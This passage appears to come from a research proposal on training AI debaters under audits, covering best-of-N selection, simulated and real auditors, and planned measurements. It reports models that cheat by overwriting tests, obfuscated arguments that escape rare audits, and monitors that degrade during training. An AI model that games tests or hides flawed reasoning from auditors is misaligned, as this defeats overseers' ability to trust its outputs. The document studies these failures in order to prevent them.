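The team reports that selecting the best of ten raised accuracy by 20% to 40%, but the benefit depended on the rules. On the programming questions, selecting by the judge's opinion of the solution alone made answers more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

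Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of one at random, made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy. This casts some doubt on the need to train the critic at all. But the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit, and stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming questions by working out a counterexample. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs also suggest that the critic needs training, since a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The Arcadia team acknowledges that selecting from ten answers may apply too little pressure for the proposer to outgrow a fixed critic.

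The method has more trouble with rare penalties, because it picks the top-ranked argument. Suppose five of ten arguments are obfuscated, each earns 1 if it escapes, and honest ones earn 0. If audits cover every argument and catch half of the flaws, at least one obfuscated argument escapes 97% of the time, and the method picks one that did. Penalties of 4 and 400 have the same effect, since both only move a caught argument to the bottom of the list.

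The developer could instead subtract the expected penalty of 2 from the score of every obfuscated argument. Obfuscated arguments would then never be selected at any audit rate, just as a rational debater would never make them. The method can therefore imitate a debater that ignores the size of penalties or one that knows the odds of being caught perfectly, but not one that learns those odds from a few catches, because nothing carries over from one question to the next. It also cannot show whether a debater would return to obfuscation once the catches stop, or develop a trick that the original model would almost never produce.

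Best-of-N is still useful for measuring the gain from obfuscation before anyone sets a penalty. The developer can compare the judge's scores for the best false arguments with those for the best honest ones. The developer should leave out the rebuttals, because they account for about 95% of the model calls. With rebuttals included, the Arcadia team paid around $500 per question, twice the price of one of the training runs above.

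### Replacing the simulated auditor

After the runs with a simulated auditor, the developer can repeat the most promising versions with a real AI auditor. Wong and colleagues' results suggest that this will be much harder. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised cheating whenever a monitor flagged it. Some monitors were real, and others were simulated by randomly flipping the true label 10% or 30% of the time. The simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors with equal or greater initial accuracy, because the simulated monitors' mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn.

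With the simulated monitors, the model's performance after training broadly followed how the average reward for cheating compared with the average reward for an honest attempt. This gives some support to the idea that training can act like rational choice. But those monitors checked every response and caught 70% or 90% of the cheating, well above the rate at which dividing by the standard deviation causes problems.

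Real monitors also got worse during training in ways that a prior test did not predict. In three runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other models that had played no part in training fell by 30% to 34%. A new auditor is therefore a poor check on the current one, so the developer needs the answer key to measure accuracy. At each of the pilot's three audit rates, obfuscation becomes profitable on average once *d* falls below 25%, and the run then no longer tests rare penalties.

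### What to measure

At regular points in training, the developer should test saved copies of the debaters on new questions, with no penalties attached, and record:

- how often the proposer defends a conclusion it has been told is false (no cases in 300 composites would put the rate below about 1%)
- how often it still claims that a prime is prime, which shows whether honest long arguments survive
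- how often the critic alleges a specific error in a sound argument, and how often the auditor condemns one
- the share of false arguments in which the auditor names the faulty statement
- the number of catches so far, and the number since obfuscation last fell.

Honest arguments need their own measure because good work can decline along with cheating. *hacktrace* (2026) penalised a model for code that a detector found suspicious. Under one penalty, only 6.2% of attempts late in training were honest successes. Under a version that ignored low suspicion scores, 17.1% were, but the model cheated somewhat more. In the number task, a proposer that admits every number is composite would have a perfect record on obfuscation but be useless.

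### Results that would count against the scheme

The developer should write down in advance which results would change its mind. Wang and colleagues did this for their chat models and found that the share of comparisons won rose by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 6.5) for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. The pilot covers a hundredfold range, so any effect of frequency should be easier to see.

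The clearest evidence against rare penalties would be more obfuscation under 1% audits than under 100% audits, without the division. The developer should compare the versions after the same number of catches as well as after the same number of debates. If the gap disappears when catches are equal, rare penalties work, but only after a longer run, which removes most of the saving. If the gap remains, something about large, infrequent corrections is harmful. Repeating the 1% version with a lower learning rate would help show whether the debater was changing too much between catches.

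Failure under full audits would be worse for the whole approach, because it would mean that even a frequent, mild penalty does not deter the debater. It would also count against the scheme if obfuscation fell but true claims about primes fell just as far. In an extreme case, 40% of Wong and colleagues' runs with their heaviest graded penalty ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

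If obfuscation stays low without audits, as it may well when the task is too easy, the pilot can't show whether audits deter it. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, cheating took hold in every unmonitored run on hard problems but in only 60% of those on easy ones. The developer should therefore run the version without audits first, and run the others only if obfuscation takes hold.
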